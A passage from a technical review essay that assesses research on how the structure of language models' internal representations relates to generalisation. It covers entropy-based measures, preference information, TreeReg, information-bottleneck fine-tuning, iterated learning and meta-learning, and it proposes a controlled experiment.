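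Conklin and colleagues take the optimality result as evidence that the simplest representation for a given level of expressivity generalises best. But good models may have low single-token complexity because they mix more context into each vector, not because they discard more information. The paper's breakdown supports this, since better models had a smaller share of token information but larger shares of bigram, trigram and four-token information. Optimality also correlated positively with performance at all four label widths, but the estimates for wider labels are less reliable.

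The link with context also appeared in the MultiBERTs, at least for QNLI. These models are all the same size, so size could not explain the link, which makes it more credible than a correlation across the 47 models alone. However, more context information did not help the MultiBERTs with SST-2, so it is not always better.

### Preference information

Preference information is the mutual information between a model's vectors and a label that marks an answer as preferred or rejected. Conklin and colleagues took 10,000 samples from the data for Tülu, a family of openly documented post-trained models. Each sample has a prompt and two answers, one preferred by raters and one rejected. The researchers estimated the entropy of all the vectors, then subtracted the average entropy within the two groups of answers.

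Suppose the vectors fall into four bins, and half come from preferred answers and half from rejected ones. Bins 1 to 4 hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the preferred answers' vectors, and 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the rejected answers' vectors. Together, the vectors fill the bins evenly, so their entropy is 2 bits. Each group alone has an entropy of 1.85 bits, so the preference information is the difference, 0.15 bits. Preference information can be at most 1 bit because the label has only two values, and 1 bit is about 0.15 on the paper's 0-to-1 scale.

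This measure uses only two labels, each with plenty of data, so it avoids the problems that rare words and long token sequences cause. But it does not show which difference between the answers the vectors reflect. If raters tended to prefer answers that were longer or used more technical vocabulary, a model could have high preference information without representing quality. Comparing pairs of answers with similar length and wording would help rule this out.

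Conklin and colleagues also examined post-training, the stage in which developers teach a pretrained model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. In the Llama family, post-trained models consistently had more preference information than their pretrained counterparts. The same was true of Gemma 3, but earlier Gemma models showed no significant pattern. Complexity changed little in either family. Conklin and colleagues interpret these results to mean that pretraining determines the broad compression and post-training edits what information it contains.

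Conklin's accompanying essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, describes a larger change. In this account, post-training replaces the target of the information bottleneck, so the model should keep information that matters for preferred answers and lose information that matters only for continuing raw text. The measurements support the first prediction in Llama and Gemma 3, but not the second. A small change in complexity does not show that the model lost anything, and information about the current token would be a poor test because good answers also require it. A better test would measure, before and after post-training, information about properties that help predict web text but don't affect the quality of an answer.

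The strong correlation with performance also needs a control for post-training, which developers use to raise benchmark scores and which can raise preference information at the same time. If the 47 models include both pretrained and post-trained versions, the correlation could partly reflect the difference between the two. Calculating it separately for each kind would be more informative.

Preference data may also overlap with what the benchmarks measure. Conklin and colleagues point out that the preferred answers in Tülu are often more relevant or more correct, which could be why preference information predicts mathematics and factual knowledge in addition to instruction following. If so, the measure partly tests whether a model's vectors distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This would make it useful, but less general than a measure of how a model organises ordinary text.

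### Size, families and tokenisers

Conklin and colleagues also calculated partial correlations, which estimate how closely structure and performance are related once differences in parameter count are taken into account. They print these values above their scatter plots but discuss only the ordinary correlations in the text. The correction can matter a great deal. For structure x, performance y and size s, the partial correlation is

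(r_xy − r_xs r_ys) / √[(1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²)].

If size correlated at 0.5 with both optimality and performance, controlling for size would reduce the correlation between them from 0.52 to 0.36. If size correlated at 0.7 with both, it would fall to 0.06. The correlation for preference information would fall less, from 0.76 to 0.53 in the second case. These values for size are only illustrations. Parameter count is an incomplete control, because a recent small model may have trained on far more and better text than an older large one.

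Models of the same family share much of their data, design and training recipe, so they are not independent either. If all the models in a family were interchangeable, there would be only six data points. A correlation of 0.52 has a p-value of about 0.0002 with 47 independent models but about 0.3 with six. The strength of the evidence is between these two cases. It would help to report the correlation within each family, and to fit the relationship on five families and predict the sixth.

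Comparing models within families would also solve a problem with the labels. Conklin and colleagues give every model the same text, but different families split it into different tokens. Llama 3.1 splits "corkscrew" into three tokens, so the label for its last vector is "crew", whereas another tokeniser might have a single label for the whole word. Because complexity depends on these labels, two families with different vocabulary sizes could differ in complexity even if they represented words in the same way. If newer families tend to have larger vocabularies and also perform better, this alone could produce a correlation between complexity and performance. The MultiBERTs don't have this problem because they share one tokeniser.

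Multiple comparisons are a smaller concern here than in the thesis. The paper reports roughly two dozen correlations with performance, and correcting for these would lower the significance threshold to about 0.002. Optimality and preference information would still be significant if the models were independent, but complexity would not. Several of the published p-values fit about 51 data points better than 47, but this discrepancy is too small to change any conclusion.

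### Benchmarks and generalisation

Even a reliable link between optimality and benchmark scores would not show that optimality predicts out-of-distribution generalisation. The six benchmarks test a mixture of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and none was built by holding particular combinations out of the models' training data. A model can do well on MMLU-Pro because its training data included more textbooks. SLOG and CFQ are better tests of out-of-distribution generalisation because they hold out structures or combinations.

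IFEval is arguably the closest of the six benchmarks to a test of compositional generalisation, because its prompts combine familiar requirements in many ways. It is also the only one that optimality did not predict, with a correlation of 0.07. The benchmark results therefore give no positive evidence that optimality is related to compositional generalisation, but they do not rule out a relationship, since IFEval scores depend heavily on post-training. Researchers could look for such evidence by comparing the measures with accuracy on newly invented words and rules, which cannot have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

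*Why the researchers at Cohere and Princeton think AI learns by forgetting* (Bhatia, 2026) reports on a podcast interview in which Conklin and co-author Tom Hosking argue that behaviour is a poor guide to what a model has learned. For example, a model can score well because test questions leaked into its training data. This reasonable concern also applies to their own validation, because they judged optimality by how well it predicts benchmark scores. If leaked questions inflate those scores, a measure that correctly identified robust models would correlate less with them.

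Bhatia adds that a model with good internal geometry may outperform a larger one on real tasks even when it scores lower on benchmarks, and presents this as the researchers' finding. The paper can't support that claim, because benchmarks were its only measure of performance. Testing it would require pairs of models with similar benchmark scores but different optimality, and new tasks to compare them on.

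Conklin and colleagues suggest stopping pretraining when optimality no longer rises, and choosing the checkpoint with the highest optimality or the largest share of preference information. They leave both uses to future work. A correlation across different models does not guarantee that either would work, because the best checkpoint within a run might not be the one with the highest optimality. Loss on held-out text is the obvious alternative, since developers already track it and it takes no more computation.

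### Rival predictors

Other measures of representations also correlate with performance. Skean and colleagues compared the layers of Pythia 410M and found that all their measures, including matrix-based entropy, were strongly related to how useful a layer's vectors were for other tasks. DiME, which roughly tests whether altered copies of the same text have similar vectors, had the strongest relationship. Skean and colleagues used distance correlation, which detects many kinds of relationship but is never negative, so it does not show whether higher or lower entropy is better. Their result could help a user choose a layer within one model, but it does not show that the same measures would rank different models correctly.

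*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) uses a different compression score, based on the information bottleneck, to compare the embeddings of more than 40 language models with the categories that people used in studies, such as birds and furniture. A lower score means a better balance between keeping the clusters simple and preserving detail. The models scored better than people but missed finer distinctions of meaning. The paper suggests that people's categories seem inefficient because they serve other purposes, such as flexible generalisation and causal reasoning. If so, the most efficient compression is not always the most useful.

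The same paper reports no correlation between its score and accuracy on MMLU, an older version of MMLU-Pro (r = −0.20, ρ = 0.51). If ρ had its usual meaning, 0.51 would be a fairly strong rank correlation, so it may be a p-value instead. That would imply a sample of only about 13 models and a 95% confidence interval for r from about −0.68 to 0.39, which is compatible with no relationship but also with one as strong as Conklin and colleagues found. The two scores also measure different things, one clusters of word meanings and the other vectors for tokens in running text. The negative result therefore doesn't refute theirs, but it shows that a link with performance can't be assumed for every measure of compression.

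*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a profile that needs only 100 general prompts. One component is the entropy floor, the lowest average uncertainty about the next token at any prompt length. Another is the effective rank of the last layer's vectors, which estimates what fraction of the available dimensions they use. Neither measures which inputs get which vectors, so the profile would be a useful baseline. If it predicted performance as well as optimality does, that would weaken the case that the relation between inputs and vectors is what matters.

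No independent group appears to have repeated the comparison of 47 models that Conklin and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Their code is public, and a replication would not need much computing. They report that the largest models take about 70 minutes each on eight H100 processors, so all 47 would take less than 450 processor-hours. A replication could add newer model families, match tokenisers where possible and test all the rival measures on the same models.

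### Models that cannot be measured from outside

All the mapping measures require a model's internal vectors. Anyone can obtain these for an open-weight model, but developers of closed models generally provide only the generated text, sometimes with probabilities for a few likely tokens. Outside researchers therefore cannot calculate complexity, optimality or preference information for many of the most capable systems. Bhatia acknowledges this limit and recommends human judgement as another source of evidence. Bhatia's article appeared on the website of Prolific, which recruits people for such studies and so has a commercial interest in this advice.

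The entropy floor could partly avoid the problem because it depends only on next-token probabilities, but providers would still have to reveal more of them than they usually do. Developers could also run the measurements on their own models and publish the results without releasing any parameters, although outsiders would then have to trust the figures or arrange for an auditor to check them.

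## Experiments that alter the mapping

To test whether the structure of a mapping makes a model generalise, researchers can change the mapping, or the pressures that shape it, and measure generalisation again. This is a stronger test than comparing checkpoints or finished models, which cannot establish cause. Researchers also have to check that the mapping changed as they intended, which they have not always done.

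### Training transformers to follow syntax trees

Murty and colleagues found that more tree-like encoders tended to generalise better. In *Sneaking Syntax into Transformer Language Models with Tree Regularization*, Nandi, Manning and Murty (2025) tested this correlation experimentally with TreeReg, a method that adds a second loss to ordinary language-model training. The added loss requires text with syntax trees, which an automatic parser can supply, and acts on a few attention heads in one layer.

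Let hⱼ be the combined output of those heads at word j, scaled to length 1. The model reads from left to right, so hⱼ can only contain information about the first j words. For a phrase that runs from word i to word j, TreeReg computes

SCIN(i, j) = sin(hⱼ, hᵢ₋₁) + sin(hⱼ₊₁, hⱼ),

where sin(x, y) is the sine of the angle between two vectors. The score is highest when the vector at the end of the phrase is at right angles to the vectors just before and just after the phrase. At the start or end of a sentence, the term for the missing neighbour is zero.

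The loss is lower when the correct split of a phrase scores higher than the alternatives. In "red apples fell", the correct split comes after "apples" and scores 2 sin(h₃, h₂). A split after "red" scores sin(h₂, h₁) + sin(h₃, h₁). Suppose h₁ and h₂ are 30 degrees apart and h₃ is at right angles to both. The scores are then 2 and 1.5, and the loss is ln(e² + e^1.5) − 2, or about 0.47. Moving h₁ and h₂ closer would lower the loss.

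Nandi and colleagues began with the question and tense tasks from the work on structural grokking. Averaged over four runs, test accuracy rose from 42% to 99.6% for questions and from 47% to 90% for tenses. Accuracy on questions settled after about 43,000 steps instead of 460,000. Their ordinary models did much worse on questions than those in the earlier study, which averaged nearly 90%, so a weak baseline may account for part of the gain.

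They also trained 16-layer models on BLLIP, a collection of news text. BLiMP tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, and SyntaxGym tests whether it gives particular words a low probability in the right contexts. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, which here comes from a different collection, the Penn Treebank.

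| Training | BLiMP | SyntaxGym | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 71.9% | 49.1 |
| TreeReg, correct trees | 74.8% | 80.0% | 44.6 |
| TreeReg, random trees | 73.4% | 71.8% | |

Random trees did not improve SyntaxGym scores, so the gain on that benchmark depends on having the right trees. But random trees produced almost half of the gain on BLiMP.

The researchers recovered trees from the model's vectors, and these closely matched the parser's trees, with an F1 score of 95 out of 100. The match was close to random in the first layer, peaked in layer 12, where they had applied the loss, and was close to random again by layer 16, so measuring only the last layer would have missed it. They compared these scores with a dedicated parser's but not with an ordinary model's, so the scores do not show how much TreeReg changed the mapping.

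The benefit could also come from the information in the trees rather than from the arrangement of the vectors. An older method, Parsing as Language Model, trains a transformer to predict trees along with words and doesn't constrain angles. It scored 75.1% on BLiMP and 80.2% on SyntaxGym, almost the same as TreeReg, although it predicted BLLIP text less well.

More syntactic structure did not always help with unfamiliar text. In one experiment, a smaller model learned to predict words from Wikipedia, while TreeReg used only parse trees from BLLIP. TreeReg raised the model's SyntaxGym score from 69.4% to 73.7% but made its perplexity on the Penn Treebank 24% worse. Nandi and colleagues suspect that the vectors TreeReg acted on were poorly trained for news text. When the model also did some word prediction on BLLIP, TreeReg improved both scores.

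### Penalising irregular combinations

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* applies a penalty that is closer to the definition of compositionality. Its homomorphism error measures how far the vector of a combination differs from what a single rule would predict from the vectors of the parts. The researchers trained transformers with and without a penalty on this error for modifiers, using the same random seeds and noise levels.

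The penalty reduced the error for modifiers (p = 0.0001) and also for sequences, which it did not target (p = 0.001). Accuracy on out-of-distribution tests also rose (p = 0.023). This is the most direct evidence so far that making a mapping more compositional improves generalisation, because the researchers altered the structure, confirmed the change and compared runs with matched seeds. But matching seeds does not equalise training loss, and the penalty could have helped by regularising the network in some more general way. A penalty that enforces an arbitrary rule of combination would test that explanation, as random trees did for TreeReg.

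*Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization* changes the architecture instead. The 2021 paper compares how much the vectors for one output predicate vary across examples with how far apart the averages for different predicates are. This ratio was consistently lower than in baseline models on both COGS and CFQ, in training and test data. The result need not contradict Conklin and Smith's finding that wider transformers generalised better although their word vectors were less regular, because they measured the encoder's vectors for input words, whereas the ratio describes the vectors from which the network predicts its output. A new architecture changes many things at once, so the lower ratio may be a by-product.

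### Adding a bottleneck during fine-tuning

The information bottleneck suggests penalising complexity directly. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, did this with BERT by minimising an approximation of

βI(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

Here β multiplies complexity, so a higher value means more compression. A small network turns BERT's sentence vector into the mean and variance of a Gaussian, and during training the classifier receives a random draw from it. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between this Gaussian and a common reference distribution, so transmitting details more precisely increases it. In one dimension, with a mean of 1 and a standard normal reference, the penalty is 3.3 bits for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 0.7 bits for a standard deviation of 1.

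The researchers fine-tuned BERT on 6,000 examples from SNLI, in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested it on 15 datasets, including SNLI's own test set. The bottleneck improved accuracy on 13 of them and raised the average across all 15 by 5.5 points. Weight decay, a standard way to limit overfitting, raised the average by 1.0 point. The researchers chose the settings for each dataset using its development data, so these gains required some examples from the new domain.

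Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also tested whether the bottleneck had removed a known shortcut. In such datasets, a classifier can often guess the answer from the second sentence alone. They trained a classifier to do this from the frozen vectors of models fine-tuned on MNLI, a similar dataset. It was right 44% of the time with ordinary fine-tuning and 36% with the bottleneck, compared with 33% by chance. However, this classifier worked from noisy draws, while the main model uses the mean of the distribution at test time, so some of the shortcut information may have remained available to the main model.

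It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from compression. Setting β to zero removes the penalty but keeps the extra layers. On three tasks tested within the same domain, this version kept 54%, 65% and 80% of the improvement over ordinary BERT. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the other domains, where it would be most relevant to generalisation.

The gains on SNLI itself also shrank from 2.7 points with 200 training examples to 0.4 points with 6,000, so they are weak evidence about pretraining on trillions of tokens. Conklin and colleagues saw complexity fall during such pretraining without any explicit penalty. Testing their account would require changing the amount of compression during pretraining.

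### Iterated learning

Iterated learning simulates how languages pass from one generation to the next. Each new learner studies the previous learner's output and then produces the data for its successor. If each learner has limited time or data, easily learned patterns survive better. Suppose, for example, that each generation retains 90% of regular expressions and 60% of irregular ones. After five generations, 59% of the regular expressions are left but only 8% of the irregular ones.

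*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, explains why neural networks might show the same preference. It argues that a network learns faster when different examples push its parameters in compatible directions. In a regular code, learning "Ann runs" also helps with "Ann sings" and "Bob runs", while in an arbitrary code it helps with neither, and the examples may interfere with each other. Repeated transmission then amplifies a small difference in learning speed.

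Vani, Schwarzer and Lu (2021), in *Iterated learning for emergent systematicity in VQA*, applied iterated learning to networks that answer questions about images. These networks assemble small modules according to a layout, which works like a short program. Networks trained with iterated learning beat baselines trained without it on two tests of new combinations, and were better at recovering the correct layouts from limited supervision.

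*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) extends iterated learning to continuous vectors. It makes the vectors passed between generations nearly discrete, so they can serve as a kind of code. On controlled image datasets, generalisation improved and the representations corresponded more closely to the factors used to generate the images.

Both studies therefore measured structure as well as performance, but in image models rather than language models. Iterated learning also restarts learners and changes how long each one trains. To isolate the effect of transmission, researchers could restart the learners on the same schedule but give them the original data instead of their predecessors' output.

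### Meta-learning on SCAN and COGS

Conklin had already tried to change what networks learn before developing the structure measures. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, trained networks so that an update based on one set of examples would also help with another. From a batch A, the algorithm computes a trial update, θ′ = θ − α∇L_A(θ), where θ stands for the network's parameters and α for the step size. It then minimises

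L_A(θ) + L_B(θ′),

where B is a second batch. For small steps, L_B(θ′) is approximately L_B(θ) − α∇L_A(θ)·∇L_B(θ). The objective therefore favours parameters for which both batches call for similar changes. Memorising a whole sentence in A is unlikely to help with B.

The researchers filled B with training examples that resembled those in A. One method counted word edits between sentences, so it might match "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table" with "The girl rolled a drink beside the table". Another compared the tree structures of the required outputs and might match the same sentence with "A sandwich changed". They also chose B at random as a control. The accuracies are averages over ten runs. The SCAN splits use maximum compound divergence, as CFQ's do, and "similar examples" means the edit method for SCAN and the tree method for COGS.

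| Test | Network | Ordinary training | Random examples in B | Similar examples in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, split 1 | Recurrent | 27.4% | 44.8% | 47.6% |
| SCAN, split 2 | Recurrent | 31.0% | 31.9% | 35.2% |
| SCAN, split 3 | Recurrent | 9.6% | 10.0% | 11.4% |
| COGS | Recurrent | 34.5% | 36.4% | 41.0% |
| COGS | Transformer | 58.6% | 64.4% | 66.7% |

The networks scored about 99.6% on in-distribution COGS sentences with or without meta-learning, so the method mainly changed how they handled new combinations. Random batches produced 5.8 of the 8.1 points the transformer gained, so most of its improvement came from the general form of the objective rather than the choice of similar sentences. The researchers tuned the method on a small sample of the COGS generalisation set but never trained on it.

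Conklin's corresponding thesis chapter is titled "Biasing Representational Structure with Meta Learning", but it contains no measurements of the mapping. Conklin explains that the project, the first of the doctorate, predates the structure measures, and suggests analysing the networks as future work. The results show that a training objective can improve compositional generalisation, but not whether it does so by making vectors more regular, by improving the decoder or in some other way.

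*Towards Understanding the Relationship between In-context Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports that a transformer generalises better after training that rewards it for learning from examples in its input, and that more such learning problems led to better generalisation. As in the earlier work, the evidence concerns performance and doesn't show what happened to the representations.

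### Simple features can dominate

Even a correct measurement of the vectors can mislead us about what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two independent features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks reported both features perfectly on held-out data and computed them from the same layer.

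*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which reviews the experiments, reports that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

Learning order explains part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers taught a network the hard feature first. The rest arises because a network can compute a complex feature in many ways. For example, it can work out whether exactly one of two inputs is on by checking "either but not both", or by checking "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". These methods leave different intermediate patterns in the vectors. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard feature first and also counted every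 pattern of the four relevant inputs.

Features that were rarer in the training data also accounted for less of the variance in the representations, as did features that came later in a transformer's output. The bias did not always favour simple features. Some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn, and one combination of optimiser and dropout slightly favoured hard features. In transformers trained on artificial English sentences, sentence structure dominated the encoder's representations, while the identity of individual nouns dominated those in the layer just before the output.

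The researchers confirmed that the network used both features. Shifting the vectors along the direction for one feature flipped the network's answers about that feature and left its answers about the other unchanged. The hard feature needed a smaller shift, so it was important despite its low variance.

Similarity analysis also gave misleading results in the same setting. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed easy ones. Keeping only the two directions with the most variance left accuracy on the easy feature perfect but reduced accuracy on the hard one to chance.

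### What this means for entropy

These experiments measured variance, but entropy estimates with limited resolution have a similar problem. Suppose four equally common inputs have the vectors (1, 0.3), (1, −0.3), (−1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3). The sign of the first coordinate is the easy feature and the sign of the second is the hard one. The exact vector gives 1 bit of information about each. Soft entropy with four reference points at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and a temperature of 0.5 gives 0.64 bits for the easy feature and 0.05 bits for the hard one. Binning each coordinate over its own range would give the same value for both features, but only because each feature has its own axis in this example.

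Overall entropy and variation also include spread that has no effect on the output. The network with two features computes its two answers as weighted sums of the last layer's activity, so at most two directions in that layer can affect them. Spread in the other directions still raises the entropy. A fall in entropy could therefore mean that a network has removed noise, or that it has weakened a complex feature it needs for difficult sentences.

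For language models, this complicates the finding that word information appears early and takes up much of the measured structure. The current word's identity is available from the start and easy to compute, whereas agreement with a distant subject is harder. If language models share the usual bias, a small or unexplained part of the vectors could contain rules that matter a great deal for generalisation. Nobody has shown this for the models that Conklin and colleagues measured, and the sentence-structure result is a reason not to assume which way the bias goes.

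Lampinen and colleagues also describe an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer add or multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them and obtain an encrypted version of the correct answer. The computation can be fully systematic even though its representations look like noise, so compositional behaviour does not logically require a regular, readable mapping.

### How much can representations still show?

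Encryption of this kind is too slow for many uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that practical constraints may push networks towards simpler representations. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, identify one such constraint, the need to tolerate noise in the parameters. They prove that two-layer linear networks with the same function can have different representations, and vice versa. But networks that tolerate this noise have much less freedom and must use representations specific to the task. Their simulations of non-linear networks support the same conclusion.

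This gives some support to Conklin and Smith's idea that noisy updates make representations more informative about the task, but not to the further inference from robustness to low entropy. Current language models are also very different from two-layer linear networks.

The amount of space a feature occupies can also affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on existing vectors, using two features that predicted the answer equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easier feature, which occupied more space. A measure of spread may therefore help predict what a model will learn next, even when it is a poor guide to what the model already computes.

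Causal interventions only partly solve the problem, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same biased tools. A strong intervention on a prominent feature can also mask the normal contribution of a weaker feature. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend describing a system's behaviour as completely as possible and then looking for the representations behind each part. For the mapping measures, this would mean adding labels relevant to the rules that a generalisation test requires, such as whether a distant subject is singular or plural, instead of relying only on neighbouring words.

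### An experiment that could settle the question

The decisive experiment would alter regularity, hold training loss fixed and test networks on new combinations. Conklin's thesis proposes a way to begin. Soft entropy is differentiable, so researchers can add a structure measure to the training objective and let gradient descent raise or lower it. SLOG would be a suitable test, and the transformers are small enough to train many times. For each random starting point, researchers would train one network under each of these conditions:

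- ordinary training;
- a penalty that raises bigram regularity;
- the same penalty with its sign reversed;
- a penalty that raises regularity for random groups of bigrams;
- a penalty on homomorphism error.

Reversing the sign is practical. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) does this for attention between syntactically related words, promoting or suppressing it during pretraining by changing one coefficient. The random groups would show whether any additional constraint helps. The homomorphism penalty is necessary because regularity does not measure whether context affects different words in the same way, as the additive and swapped squares showed.

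Researchers would compare the networks at the same training loss and again after the same number of steps, since a penalty can slow learning. They should choose the strength of each penalty using sentence types that are not in the final test. If accuracy on new structures rises with bigram regularity and falls when the penalty's sign is reversed, regularity contributes to generalisation. If only the homomorphism penalty helps, the rule of combination matters and the entropy measures do not capture it. If neither penalty has an effect, the earlier correlations probably reflect how far training had progressed.

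A network might satisfy the entropy penalty by stretching its vectors without changing its function. To rule this out, researchers should confirm the change with a measure that training did not target, such as the share of variation due to interactions between words and contexts. They should also edit the vectors to check that the decoder uses the new structure.

The experiment is feasible. In the meta-learning study, the ordinary transformer's accuracy on COGS had a standard deviation of 3.7 points across runs. If SLOG accuracy varies by a similar amount, about 25 networks per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference between two conditions. The total would be 125 networks, not many more than the 100 that Conklin and Smith compared on SLOG. If regularity did matter, researchers could then continue pretraining a published OLMo2 checkpoint under the same conditions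 and test it on sentences with newly invented words.
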